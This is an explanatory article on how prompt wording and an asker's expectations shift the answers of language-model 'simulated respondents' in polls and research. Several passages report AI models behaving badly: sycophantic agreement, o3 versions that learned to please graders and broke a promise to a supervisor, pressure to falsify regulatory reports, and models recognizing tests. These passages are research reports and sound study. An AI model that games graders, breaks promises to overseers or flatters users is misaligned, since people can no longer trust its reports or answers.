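# How the wording of a prompt and the asker's expectations shape the views of simulated people

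## What is a simulated respondent, and why does it matter who asks?

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers questions as if it were a described person. The person may be invented, such as a retired nurse in Ohio, or real, in which case the model works from that person's earlier answers. Social scientists, pollsters, companies and political campaigns now question thousands of these respondents at a time, and often report the results much as they would a survey of people.

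Simulating respondents is fast and cheap, and it gives a larger role to the asker, meaning whoever writes the prompt, whether a researcher, a pollster, a company or an AI developer. In an ordinary survey the asker chooses the questions and the respondents answer with their own opinions, but in a simulation the asker also describes the respondent. The wording of the question, the order of the answer options, the description of the person and any hint of the study's purpose are all in one block of text, and the model produces its answer from that text. Some changes to the text would also change a real person's answer and others would not, and most of the difficulty is in telling them apart.

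### How a language model answers as somebody

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. More precisely, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates the probability $p(x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$ of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), the paper that most work on simulated survey samples builds on, illustrates this with the phrase "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. After "Can you eat", the reverse is true. To write a passage, the program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

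A model trained only in this way, on a large body of text, is called a base model. It continues any text it is given, in the same voice. Given the first half of an angry letter to a newspaper, it writes the second half. For most public chatbots, developers then train the model further, on examples of good replies and on judgments of which reply is better, until it reliably answers as a helpful assistant. That assistant has its own manner, which a persona has to displace. It may also show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the person it is talking to more than the facts or its role warrant.

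The second stage can also make answers less varied. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which a model with this assistant training chose between two answers, once per request. It chose the same answer in all 200 requests. When asked to describe the whole distribution in a single reply, the model gave the correct split, 70 to 30. So a thousand copies of one simulated person may all give the same answer, even where the model has good information about how real people divide.

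A persona prompt is the text that tells the model which person to answer as. A short one might read:

> You are a 61-year-old woman living in a small town in Ohio. You retired from nursing two years ago. You describe yourself as politically moderate, and you drive almost everywhere.
>
> Answer the following survey question as this person would. Reply with one option only.
>
> The town council is considering closing Main Street to cars on weekends. Do you support or oppose this?
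>
> Strongly support / Somewhat support / Somewhat oppose / Strongly oppose / Don't know

Verasight, a survey company, prompted a model to answer as each of its own respondents and got back 1,500 answers to a question about approval of President Trump. It randomized whether the options ran from "strongly approve" downward or the other way, as it does for humans. In more elaborate versions, the simulated person also has something to read. The Harvard Ash Center describes personas with access to articles from particular news outlets, so the asker also has to choose the outlets.

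### Silicon samples and digital twins

A silicon sample is a set of simulated respondents built to stand in for a survey sample. Argyle and colleagues coined the term while working with GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. They prompted it with first-person autobiographies. Each gave a real survey participant's traits, such as race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", which the model completed.

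The sampling step answers an obvious objection, that people who write on the internet do not resemble the electorate. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a backstory, the overall vote share is

$$P(V)=\sum_B P(V\mid B)\,P(B).$$

GPT-3's own distribution of backgrounds, $P(B)$, reflects its training text, so the researchers replaced it with backstories from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey with a nationally representative sample. The model then has to supply only $P(V\mid B)$, how a person with a given background votes. The method depends on the model getting that part right, a property the researchers named algorithmic fidelity.

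The silicon sample came fairly close to the human respondents on vote choice. It underestimated the Republican share of the two-party presidential vote in 2012 (39.1%, against 40.4% among the humans) and 2016 (43.2% against 47.7%). Its largest miss was an overestimate in 2020 (47.2% against 41.2%), an election later than anything in GPT-3's training text. Each person's simulated vote matched their real one 85% to 89% of the time.

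The averages obscure a large gap between strong partisans, for whom agreement was 97% in every year, and pure independents, for whom it was between 53% and 62%, not much better than guessing. The backstory included party and ideology, so the prompt had nearly given away a strong Republican's answer, and the model added little when the description left the answer open.

In the same study, 2,873 people read short lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans and guessed whether a person or a computer had written each one. They judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists to be human. The simulated answers were therefore plausible, but that is little evidence that the people being simulated would agree with them.

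A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from data about one real person and meant to answer as that person would, which Argyle and colleagues did not claim their simulations could do. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, say twins are usually made by filling the prompt with the person's earlier survey answers, interview transcripts and other personal information. In the best-known case, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people and built a twin of each. The twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook it two weeks later. For example, if someone matched 80% of their earlier answers and their twin matched 68%, the twin would score 85%.

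Later results are less encouraging. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. One likely reason is that the questions were too far from the material used to build the twins. A twin built from a long interview should do best on questions close to what the interview covered. The polling firm Gallup has been building twins from interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel, and is now measuring how fast accuracy falls as questions move further from the interview topics. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter promise that Gallup will not use the twins for its published population estimates and will never present their output as human answers.

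### Who uses them, and for what

Simulated respondents appeal to pollsters because they always answer, while few people do. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) puts the share of Americans who complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts at roughly 0.5 to 2 percent. Whether simulated respondents help is doubtful so far. Across 14 Senate races in the 2026 midterms, Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a typical error on the margin of 8.3 points for simulated polls and 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Verasight sells surveys of people, so it has an interest in the answer, but election results are a firmer benchmark than another survey would be.

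Market research is an easier use for simulated respondents. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes a free-text reaction to a product, and software then converts the text into a rating by comparing it with reference statements. Across 57 surveys on personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses, the method reproduced people's ranking of what they would buy about 90% as reliably as people reproduce their own. Campaigns have begun to test messages on simulated focus groups, which are the subject of *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026). *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) lists twins that would negotiate, work or date on their owner's behalf. There are also more speculative proposals to predict what treatment an unconscious patient would want, to have AI representatives speak for citizens in policy discussions, and to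 estimate what people would value after reflection.

Simulated answers have to meet different standards depending on their use. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, separates forecasts from measurements. An election forecast needs no interviews, and any model that predicts the count is a good one. A statement about what the public thinks today claims to be a measurement, so it matters whether real people answered. 50+1 (2026), a site that averages polls, excludes simulated ones for similar reasons. It adds that going from 500 to 50,000 simulated respondents brings no new information about the public, only more draws from the same model.

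Simulated respondents are easily mistaken for real people. In March 2026 an organization that campaigns on maternal health published Heartland Forward's *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026), in which nearly 60% of "respondents" reported that they or someone close to them had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth. The respondents were simulations by a company named Aaru. The accompanying text advertised the method as free of bias, respondent fatigue and interviewer effects. Simulated people don't get tired, but somebody still chose the questions and the data behind each one, and those choices can bias the answers even without an interviewer. The news site Axios then reported, in *Olivia Walton* (2026), that "a majority of people" trust their own doctors and nurses. An editor's note later added that Aaru is an AI simulation firm.

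### What askers do to human respondents

Survey researchers and psychologists knew long before language models that the person asking a question affects the answer. A response effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is put rather than what it asks about. The standard way to find one is a split-ballot experiment, which gives random halves of a sample different wordings. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many of these for *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In one, some people were asked whether the United States should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should "allow" them. Forbidding a speech means the same as not allowing it, yet the share who would not allow the speeches was around 20 points higher than the share who would forbid them.

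In a 1962 paper, the psychologist Martin Orne gave the name demand characteristics to the cues from which participants guess an experiment's purpose. Looking for a task so dull that people would quit, he once gave volunteers about 2,000 sheets of additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working until he came back. They were still working five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up. People will do a great deal to be good subjects, including giving the result they believe the experimenter wants. A change in answers caused by this guess is called a demand effect. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies Orne's idea to simulated people, for whom an overly directive prompt can be such a cue.

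An experimenter's expectations can also affect results without anyone guessing what they are. In the early 1960s, Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode randomly assigned ordinary laboratory rats to students. They told some students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and others that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. The rats that were described as good at mazes did better.

The most famous case is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A retired teacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him in Berlin in the 1900s. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes fitting the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials where he could see the questioner, but in only 6% of the 35 where he certainly could not. Questioners unknowingly leaned forward a little after posing a problem and jerked their heads up slightly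 when the taps reached the right number, and the horse stopped at the jerk.

A control that only partly removes a cue can seem to prove that the cue does not matter. In Pfungst's earlier attempts, Hans wore smaller blinders supplied by von Osten, and it was often unclear whether he could see around the edge. Anyone who counted these doubtful trials as blind would have concluded that the horse did not need to see the questioner. Several observers did conclude this, some of them in the newspapers.

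### Leakage and laundering

A simulated respondent receives only the asker's text, without tone of voice or posture. Two terms help describe what can go wrong with that text.

When a change of prompt shifts a simulated person's answer, leakage is the part of the shift that the real person would not have shown. The rest is not leakage, because real people have response effects too, and a faithful simulation should reproduce them. Laundering happens when somebody reports the answer and presents a view that came from the asker's choices as the considered view of someone else.

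In the example of the retired nurse and the plan to close Main Street, suppose a consulting firm is working for a council that wants the closure.

The firm might ask whether she supports "making Main Street safe for families by closing it to cars on weekends". This question is badly worded, and real nurses in Ohio would probably lean toward yes as well. A simulation that leans the same way by the same amount is working correctly. Both the problem and its solutions are old. The firm can rewrite the question, or split the sample and test different wordings to see how much the wording matters.

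Suppose instead that the question is neutral, but the prompt opens by saying that the firm hopes to show the council how popular the plan is, and simulated support rises from 40% to 70%. If real women of her description would move from 40% to 45% after the same opening, then 5 points of the shift are an ordinary demand effect and the other 25 are leakage. The leakage comes from the model's tendency to give the answer the asker wants, and measuring it requires asking real people.

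In the last version, the designer believes that any sensible nurse would favor the closure, and so adds to the simulated nurse's description that she worries about traffic injuries. The prompt asks what she would say after weighing the evidence, and supplies three studies, all favorable to the closure. The model follows its instructions and answers "strongly support", and the firm tells the council that older residents support the plan once they have thought it through. The firm is presenting the designer's opinion as the residents' own. The model has not flattered anyone, and a better or less sycophantic one would have given the same answer.

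None of this requires bad faith. Von Osten believed in his horse, and the designer may sincerely think the added worry is realistic. Leakage can also occur without laundering, as when a researcher finds the 25-point gap and publishes it with both versions of the prompt. Laundering is hardest to catch when the claim concerns a reflective verdict, meaning what a person would conclude after more information, time and careful thought. A simulated poll figure can be checked against a real poll, but the nurse has never done the reflection that the firm reports, so her answer today does not settle whether the report was wrong.

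## By what routes does the asker's wording reach the answer?

The asker's wording can reach a simulated answer by four routes, any of which can produce leakage. The model may treat the wording as evidence about who is answering (prediction). The layout of the options may affect the output regardless of what the options mean (format). The model may have learned in training to agree with whoever is asking (training). Finally, the model may infer the study's purpose and answer accordingly (recognition).

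### Leakage is the difference between two shifts

Take two prompts, $q$ and $q'$, that describe the same person and differ in one respect. Let $S(q)$ be the share of simulated respondents who choose a given answer under $q$, and let $H(q)$ be the share of matching real people who choose it when they face the same version. Leakage is

$$L = [S(q') - S(q)] - [H(q') - H(q)].$$

In the Main Street example, simulated support moved 30 points and real support would have moved 5, so $L$ is 25 points. Leakage can also be negative. The choice between "forbid" and "allow" moved Schuman and Presser's respondents by around 20 points, so a simulation that moved by only 5 would have a leakage of −15. Real respondents never see some features of a prompt, such as whether the nurse's age comes before or after her job. Changing that order cannot change a real nurse's answer, so the second bracket is zero and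 any simulated shift is leakage.

Under the definition, a simulation should be as sensitive to wording as people are. If real people's answers differ by 20 points between two wordings, a simulation that gives the same figure for both is wrong by at least 10 points on one of them. It also can't help a researcher find out which wordings in a draft questionnaire distort the answers. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, allow that an insensitive model might still suit someone who wants a respondent immune to bias.

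A simulation can match people's answers to one version of a question and still respond wrongly to a change in it. Tjuatja and colleagues altered questions from a Pew Research Center panel to make 2,578 pairs. Some of the changes, such as reversing the options or adding "don't know", are known to shift people's answers, while others, such as typos and scrambled letters, are known not to. A humanlike model would respond only to the first group. None of the nine models did this consistently, and all of them shifted on typos. Models trained on human feedback tended to react less than their base versions to the changes that move people, and more to the typos. A model's success at reproducing real opinion distributions was also a poor guide to whether its shifts resembled human ones. These are 2023 models, and the researchers compared them with the direction of effects in earlier human studies,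 not with people answering the same pairs, so the results do not give a value for $L$.

Measuring $L$ requires answers from real people to both versions. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) uses surveys that provide them, including a British round of the European Social Survey. Respondents in that round answered 13 main questions, then nine supplementary ones that depended on the form they had been assigned. Simulated respondents go through the same sequence, and the benchmark compares how answers change from one form to another.

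Even with 500 real people on each version, the margin of error on the human shift is about 6 points when opinion is near an even split. Averaging can also hide leakage. If a wording moves simulated Democrats up 10 points and simulated Republicans down 10, while real people of both parties do not shift, $L$ is zero for an evenly divided sample.

### Prediction: the wording as a clue to the person

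A language model continues text, and the whole prompt affects which continuations are likely. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set out a version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, in its first round of training. In their view, later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one chatbot users talk to.

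Some of the evidence comes from odd side effects of training. A model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as a writer in the late nineteenth century might. Models trained to write code with security flaws began to say they wanted to harm people. The second effect went away when the training prompts explicitly asked for flawed code, because the same code then implied a programmer following a request rather than a malicious one.

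Marks and colleagues write about the Assistant, so applying their account to simulated respondents is an extension, but a natural one. A persona prompt describes a character, and the rest of the prompt gives further clues about that character, whether or not the asker meant it to.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the description of a simulated person fits two kinds of people equally well, walkers and drivers. Walkers favor closing Main Street to cars with probability 0.8 and drivers with probability 0.3. Under a neutral question, the model should predict

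$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55.$$

Now the asker uses a loaded phrase, "making Main Street safe for families". Suppose that in the text the model learned from, this phrase is three times as common around walkers as around drivers. The odds that the person is a walker go from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 0.75, and the prediction becomes

$$0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.675.$$

Support has risen by 12.5 points. A model with no tendency to please anyone would give the same result, because the calculation doesn't include the asker's wishes.

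How much of the 12.5-point shift is leakage depends on how much the phrase changes real people's answers. In a split-ballot experiment the researcher assigns the wordings at random, so the phrase carries no information about who received it, and half of its readers are still drivers. If the phrase persuades nobody, real support stays at 55% and the whole shift is leakage. The model's inference would have been sound for a letter to a newspaper, where the writer picks her own phrases, but in a survey the asker picks them.

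However many loaded phrases the asker adds, they can raise the prediction only to 0.8, the level of support the model would predict if it were certain that the person was a walker. Simulated support of 0.9 would have to have some other cause. The effect is also smaller when the description is more informative. If the prompt had already made it 95% likely that the person was a walker, the same phrase would raise the prediction only from 0.775 to 0.791. Wording should therefore matter most for the people a short description reveals least about, such as the independents whose votes GPT-3 could barely predict in the study by Argyle and colleagues.

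Real models do react to clues this small. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that language models sometimes gave a different spread of answers to World Values Survey questions depending on whether "God" had a capital letter, or whether "organisation" had its British or American spelling. People who make those choices differently probably differ in other ways too, so prediction is a plausible cause, but models can also react to small changes in text for no reason anyone can identify. The remedy there was to ask each question in 6 to 20 paraphrases.

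Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. They describe a range of views, from a model that has its own goals and only acts the part of the Assistant to a neutral simulator with no goals. One of their experiments counts against a purely neutral simulator. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished user message that promised a coin flip, with heads leading to a harmless dice problem and tails to a script for poisoning a city's water. Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants of the test, the base model typically stayed near even odds.

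So the Assistant's preferences affected words that were not the Assistant's. One explanation Marks and colleagues offer is "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits show up in other characters. If that happens to a simulated nurse, her answers will lean toward the developer's choices as well as the asker's, and no rewording of the question will reveal it. They also think that much heavier later training could make their account less accurate, though they had not noticed this during 2025.

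### Format: the pull of position and label

Researchers often survey a model by listing the answer options in the prompt as A, B, C and so on, then reading the probability the model gives to each letter as the next token. Anything that makes the letter A more likely then raises the measured support for whichever opinion is labeled A.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, measured this pull directly. They put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, with no persona, and shuffled the answers among the letters. For a question with $k$ options, they defined

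$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{“A”}) - \frac{1}{k},$$

where $P(\text{“A”})$ is the average probability of the letter A over the shuffled versions. A model that responded only to content would score zero, since each answer spends equal time beside the A. All the models showed substantial A-bias. People who read a printed list also favor options near the top, but the models' bias persisted when the A option appeared elsewhere in the list, so the letter itself had an effect.

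Averaging over versions with shuffled options cancels the pull. The base models' answers then split almost evenly on nearly every question, including whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which nearly everyone in the census data says no. The format had been determining the answer where the models had little opinion of their own. Shuffling the options therefore works well for correcting a distorted opinion, but it can't produce an opinion the model lacks.

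The names of scale points also affect the answers. *Measuring the Machine* found that models consistently gave more weight to "somewhat important" than to "moderately important", and little to "rather important", regardless of what the labels meant. On ten-point scales the models' probabilities were so unstable that the paper had to group them into positive and negative.

The direction of the pull also varies. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian leanings in language models, cites a survey study in which models favored the last option shown, but found in its own check that reversing the options barely moved the average answer. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports a difference of about 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the two orders for a small model answering under persona prompts.

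### Training: the habit of agreeing

Some of the judgments used to turn a base model into an assistant come from human raters, who choose the better of two replies. Developers train a preference model on these choices to score replies as the raters would, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot toward high-scoring replies. If the raters even mildly favor replies that agree with the user, the chatbot may learn to agree with users.

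Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for that preference in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data. They had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and estimated how much each feature raised the chance that a rater would choose a reply. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. However, no single feature changed the chance by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also raised it.

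They also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the user's mistake above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Some forms of sycophancy grew during reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present before that stage, so the raters' preferences could explain only part of it.

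Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization makes the problem worse. Consider a user who states a mistaken belief. Let $p$ be the share of the model's replies that agree before optimization, and let $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ be the average scores of agreeing and correcting replies. For light optimization of strength $\beta$, their result implies that the share of agreeing replies changes by approximately

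$$\beta\, p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0).$$

Training toward higher-scoring replies increases agreement only where agreeing replies score better on average. The increase is largest where the model was undecided, because it scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's initial probability of agreeing. This product is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and less than 0.05 when $p$ is 0.95. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the best-scoring of many replies raised sycophancy on those prompts and lowered it on the others. These experiments used factual questions, but a small scoring advantage for agreement may have one of its largest effects on survey questions about opinions, since they have no correct answer to constrain the model.

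Newer data suggest that raters are less to blame for models' agreeableness. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) counted how often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies and subtracted how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, and only 1.5 in a set collected across five countries to capture diverse values. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was warranted.

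Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of pressure. One is in training, where developers now often use a language model as the judge, with written criteria. A small model trained on criteria that stressed values such as empathy and social harmony agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than one trained on criteria that played those values down. The other source, which had the largest effect, arose when models were in use. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

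A persona prompt and a chatbot's profile both describe a person just before the question, but the persona prompt tells the model to be that person, while the profile describes the person it is advising. The figure therefore does not carry over directly, and whether models stay sycophantic inside a role needs its own experiments. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, also found that they could adjust flattery and agreement with false claims separately inside a model, so making a chatbot flatter less need not stop it from agreeing with false claims.

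Models can learn to please automatic graders as well as human raters. Much reinforcement learning now uses such graders, for example programs that check whether code works. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader wanted one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the roles reversed. Any difference between the two copies' behavior shows whose wishes the model follows.

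In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool, and then needed that tool to finish. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial style choices, such as which quotation marks to use.

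In a second test of honesty, where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, the gap between the copies was again small for the early version and large for the late one. Højmark and colleagues therefore think the change may extend beyond programming, though they make firm claims only about the situations they tested, which did not include surveys. In a survey, a model that has learned to serve whoever scores its work might treat the asker as the scorer, and an asker who reveals a hoped-for result would then be telling it how to score well.

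Prediction and preference training can produce the same shift in a model's answers. Many tests of sycophancy open with a line such as "I am a 38-year-old PhD candidate" and check whether the answer moves toward what such a person would think. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that this may confuse sycophancy with ordinary tailoring to the user. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. Comparing a chatbot with the base model it was built on helps separate the effects of prediction and training. Raters never scored the base model's replies, so if both models show the same shift, preference training isn't needed to explain it.

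### Recognition: working out what the study is for

Orne's volunteers had to guess an experiment's purpose from hints in the room. A model may have much more information, since its training text can include survey textbooks and published accounts of the classic experiments. It may recognize the design, infer which result the researcher would count as a success, and answer in line with that result. Its answers could also shift away from that result if it infers that a sensible person should not be swayed by the manipulation.

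Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem. When a prompt stated what the grader wanted, some models identified the setup as a test. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Another called the grader's stated preference a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. This is one reason the researchers planted the beliefs through training. Reading a model's written reasoning does not fully solve the problem either. They cite work at Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading.

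Recognition can also spoil the measurement of leakage. Suppose a model has read about the "forbid" and "allow" experiment and reproduces the published 20-point gap from memory. Its shift equals the human shift, so $L$ is zero for that question, but the model could still show any amount of leakage on a new question with the same kind of wording change. A fair test needs human results that the model cannot have seen. There is some dispute about whether it helps to tell the model what a study is testing.

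### What better models are likely to change

Format effects should shrink as models improve, and there is some evidence that they have. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports strong position effects in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and much weaker ones in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. But the tasks were questions with correct answers, and a model that can identify the correct answer is less likely to choose an option because of its position. An opinion question about a vaguely described person gives the model less basis for choosing, so position can have more influence.

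A model's tendency to agree depends more on what developers reward than on how capable the model is. Shapira and colleagues show that penalizing agreement during training could in principle stop optimization from increasing sycophancy, but Højmark and colleagues expect models' tendency to cater to graders to grow as companies scale up reinforcement learning.

Prediction and recognition are likely to get stronger as models improve, because a better model picks up fainter clues about who uses a phrase and is more likely to recognize a famous experiment. It might also infer that a pollster chose the phrase, so the phrase is weak evidence about the respondent, but only if the prompt makes the survey's design clear.

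The errors that remain may be harder to notice. A shift of several points caused by a typo is obviously an error, but if a woman is asked about "safe streets for families" and the model treats her as probably a walker, it gives an answer that a real walker might well have given.

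## How much do question wording and option order change simulated answers?

In small language models, moving an answer option from one end of a list to the other can change the result completely. Larger models are steadier, but they seldom react as people do. Their answers shift with details that people ignore, and sometimes don't change when people's answers would. Most experiments on this asked a model for its own opinion or told it only to answer as "a U.S. voter", so they give just a rough idea of how a simulated person with a detailed description would behave.

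### Option order

Human respondents tend to favor options near the top of a printed list, but those near the end when an interviewer reads the list aloud. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* notes that both effects are generally modest.

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) tested nine models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They made eleven variations of each question, with changes such as reversed options, rewording and typos. Each model answered the original and every variation 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews.

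All nine models favored whichever option came last. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B chose an option more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first. Since no share can exceed 100%, the option's share when listed first must have been below 5%, but the increase could have been 2 percentage points or 90. The cause is also unclear. In the paper's example, the numbers stay in place when the first and last options are swapped, so the last option always has the highest number, and the models could be favoring either its position or its number. Kang (2026) reports in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* that a later version of the experiment covered 18 models and found the same preference in almost all of them.

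Base models tend to err in the other direction. In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied parallel-forms reliability, the survey research standard that a respondent should give the same answer to two versions of a question that mean the same thing. They used 1,235 opinion questions, each with five rewordings of the answer scale and six orderings of the options, in four label formats. Eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered both before assistant training (base) and after it (instruction-tuned).

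The base models leaned toward the first option and sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question. Instruction tuning roughly halved the variance of their answers. Lower variance makes a model more reliable without making it more accurate, because a model that always gave the same wrong answer would have no variance.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* that the base version of Mistral Nemo answered "support" to every policy question when that option came first, and "oppose" to every question when the order was reversed. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gave the same survey experiment to people and models. Fewer than 1% of human answers were invalid, and base models gave invalid answers significantly more often than instruction-tuned ones.

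Option order affects people's answers too, but simulations can greatly exaggerate the effect and often reverse its direction. A prompt is closer to a printed form, where people tend to favor options near the top, than to a spoken interview, yet the instruction-tuned models in the study by Rupprecht and colleagues leaned toward the bottom of the list. The causes probably differ as well. Survey researchers explain much of the human effect by satisficing, or settling for the first acceptable answer to save effort, but a language model has no effort to save. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) warns for this reason against treating similar distributions of answers as evidence of similar processes.

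### Scale direction, labels and the form of the answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 international opinion questions in different formats. They varied whether the answer scale ran from, for example, "very important" down or "not at all important" up, and whether the model answered with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the differences between 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, about a third of one step on a four-point scale. Changes of format alone frequently moved the models' answers by more than that.

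This result is a concern for anyone using a model to compare cultures, since the layout of a question could affect answers more than the country does. It doesn't measure leakage, because real people may also answer differently when a scale is reversed. Switching between numbers and words is a clearer case, because a person who means "rather important" has the same opinion whether she writes the phrase or the number beside it. A large shift in answers between those two formats therefore has no obvious human counterpart.

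Even instruction-tuned models gave more consistent answers without option labels when Kandlinger and colleagues put the options in random order. The researchers suggest that labels can have conflicting meanings, because the model has to treat B as meaning "oppose" when B may have other associations from training.

Simulated answers also depend on how they are collected. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow* (2024) reports that models gave substantively different answers to a political questionnaire when the prompt did not force them to pick an option, and that their answers also changed with the way the prompt forced a choice. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites evidence that a model's most probable first token often doesn't match the answer it gives in its own words. This casts doubt on the common practice of inferring opinions from the probabilities of A, B and C.

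Khan and colleagues found another such effect when models compared job applicants' cover letters that expressed contrasting cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before their ratings significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales mattered much less.

### Middle options and "don't know"

Some respondents have no firm view, and the options offered determine their answers. Many choose the midpoint if the scale has one. Some who would have answered "don't know" also choose the midpoint if the researcher removes that option.

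The larger models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested moved toward the center when a midpoint was available, as people do. On eleven-point scales, all but the smallest model chose the middle more often than any other option. Removing "don't know" barely affected the larger models, and only a few smaller ones moved weakly toward the center. Simulations therefore reproduce the direction of the midpoint effect but mostly lack the effect of removing "don't know", so leakage would be negative for a question that relied on that second effect.

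Including a neutral option can change a study's conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality, based on prompts that forced it to choose between saving people in one country or another. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with a four-point scale that had no neutral option, and again found a ranking. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so the ranking appeared only when that option was missing. Real respondents would surely choose a neutral option often too, but not every time.

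### Rewording and typos

Rupprecht and colleagues counted how often an altered question produced exactly the same tally of 25 answers as the original. The tallies often matched for more than half of the questions with Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-1.5-Pro. With the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, they matched for fewer than 5%.

This measure reflects both sensitivity to the prompt and randomness in the answers. A model that split evenly between two options would match its own earlier tally only about 11% of the time, even with the same prompt. The small models answered more randomly, so the advantage of large models is probably real but smaller than it looks.

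Rewording a whole question affected most models more than replacing five words with synonyms. Replacing a letter with a wrong one affected them more than swapping two letters, perhaps because people often swap letters when typing and the training text contains many examples. Rewording the question and reversing its options together had the largest effect on eight of the nine models. Real prompts differ in many ways at once, and *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, by Crainic, Yee and Koh, measures the variance across whole sets of them.

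The researchers classed rewording as a change that doesn't affect people's answers, which is doubtful. "Forbid" and "not allow" are paraphrases, yet people answer them very differently. A language model wrote the study's paraphrases, and although the researchers checked them by hand, some may have changed the meaning slightly. When simulated answers shift after rewording, real people's answers could therefore shift in the same way.

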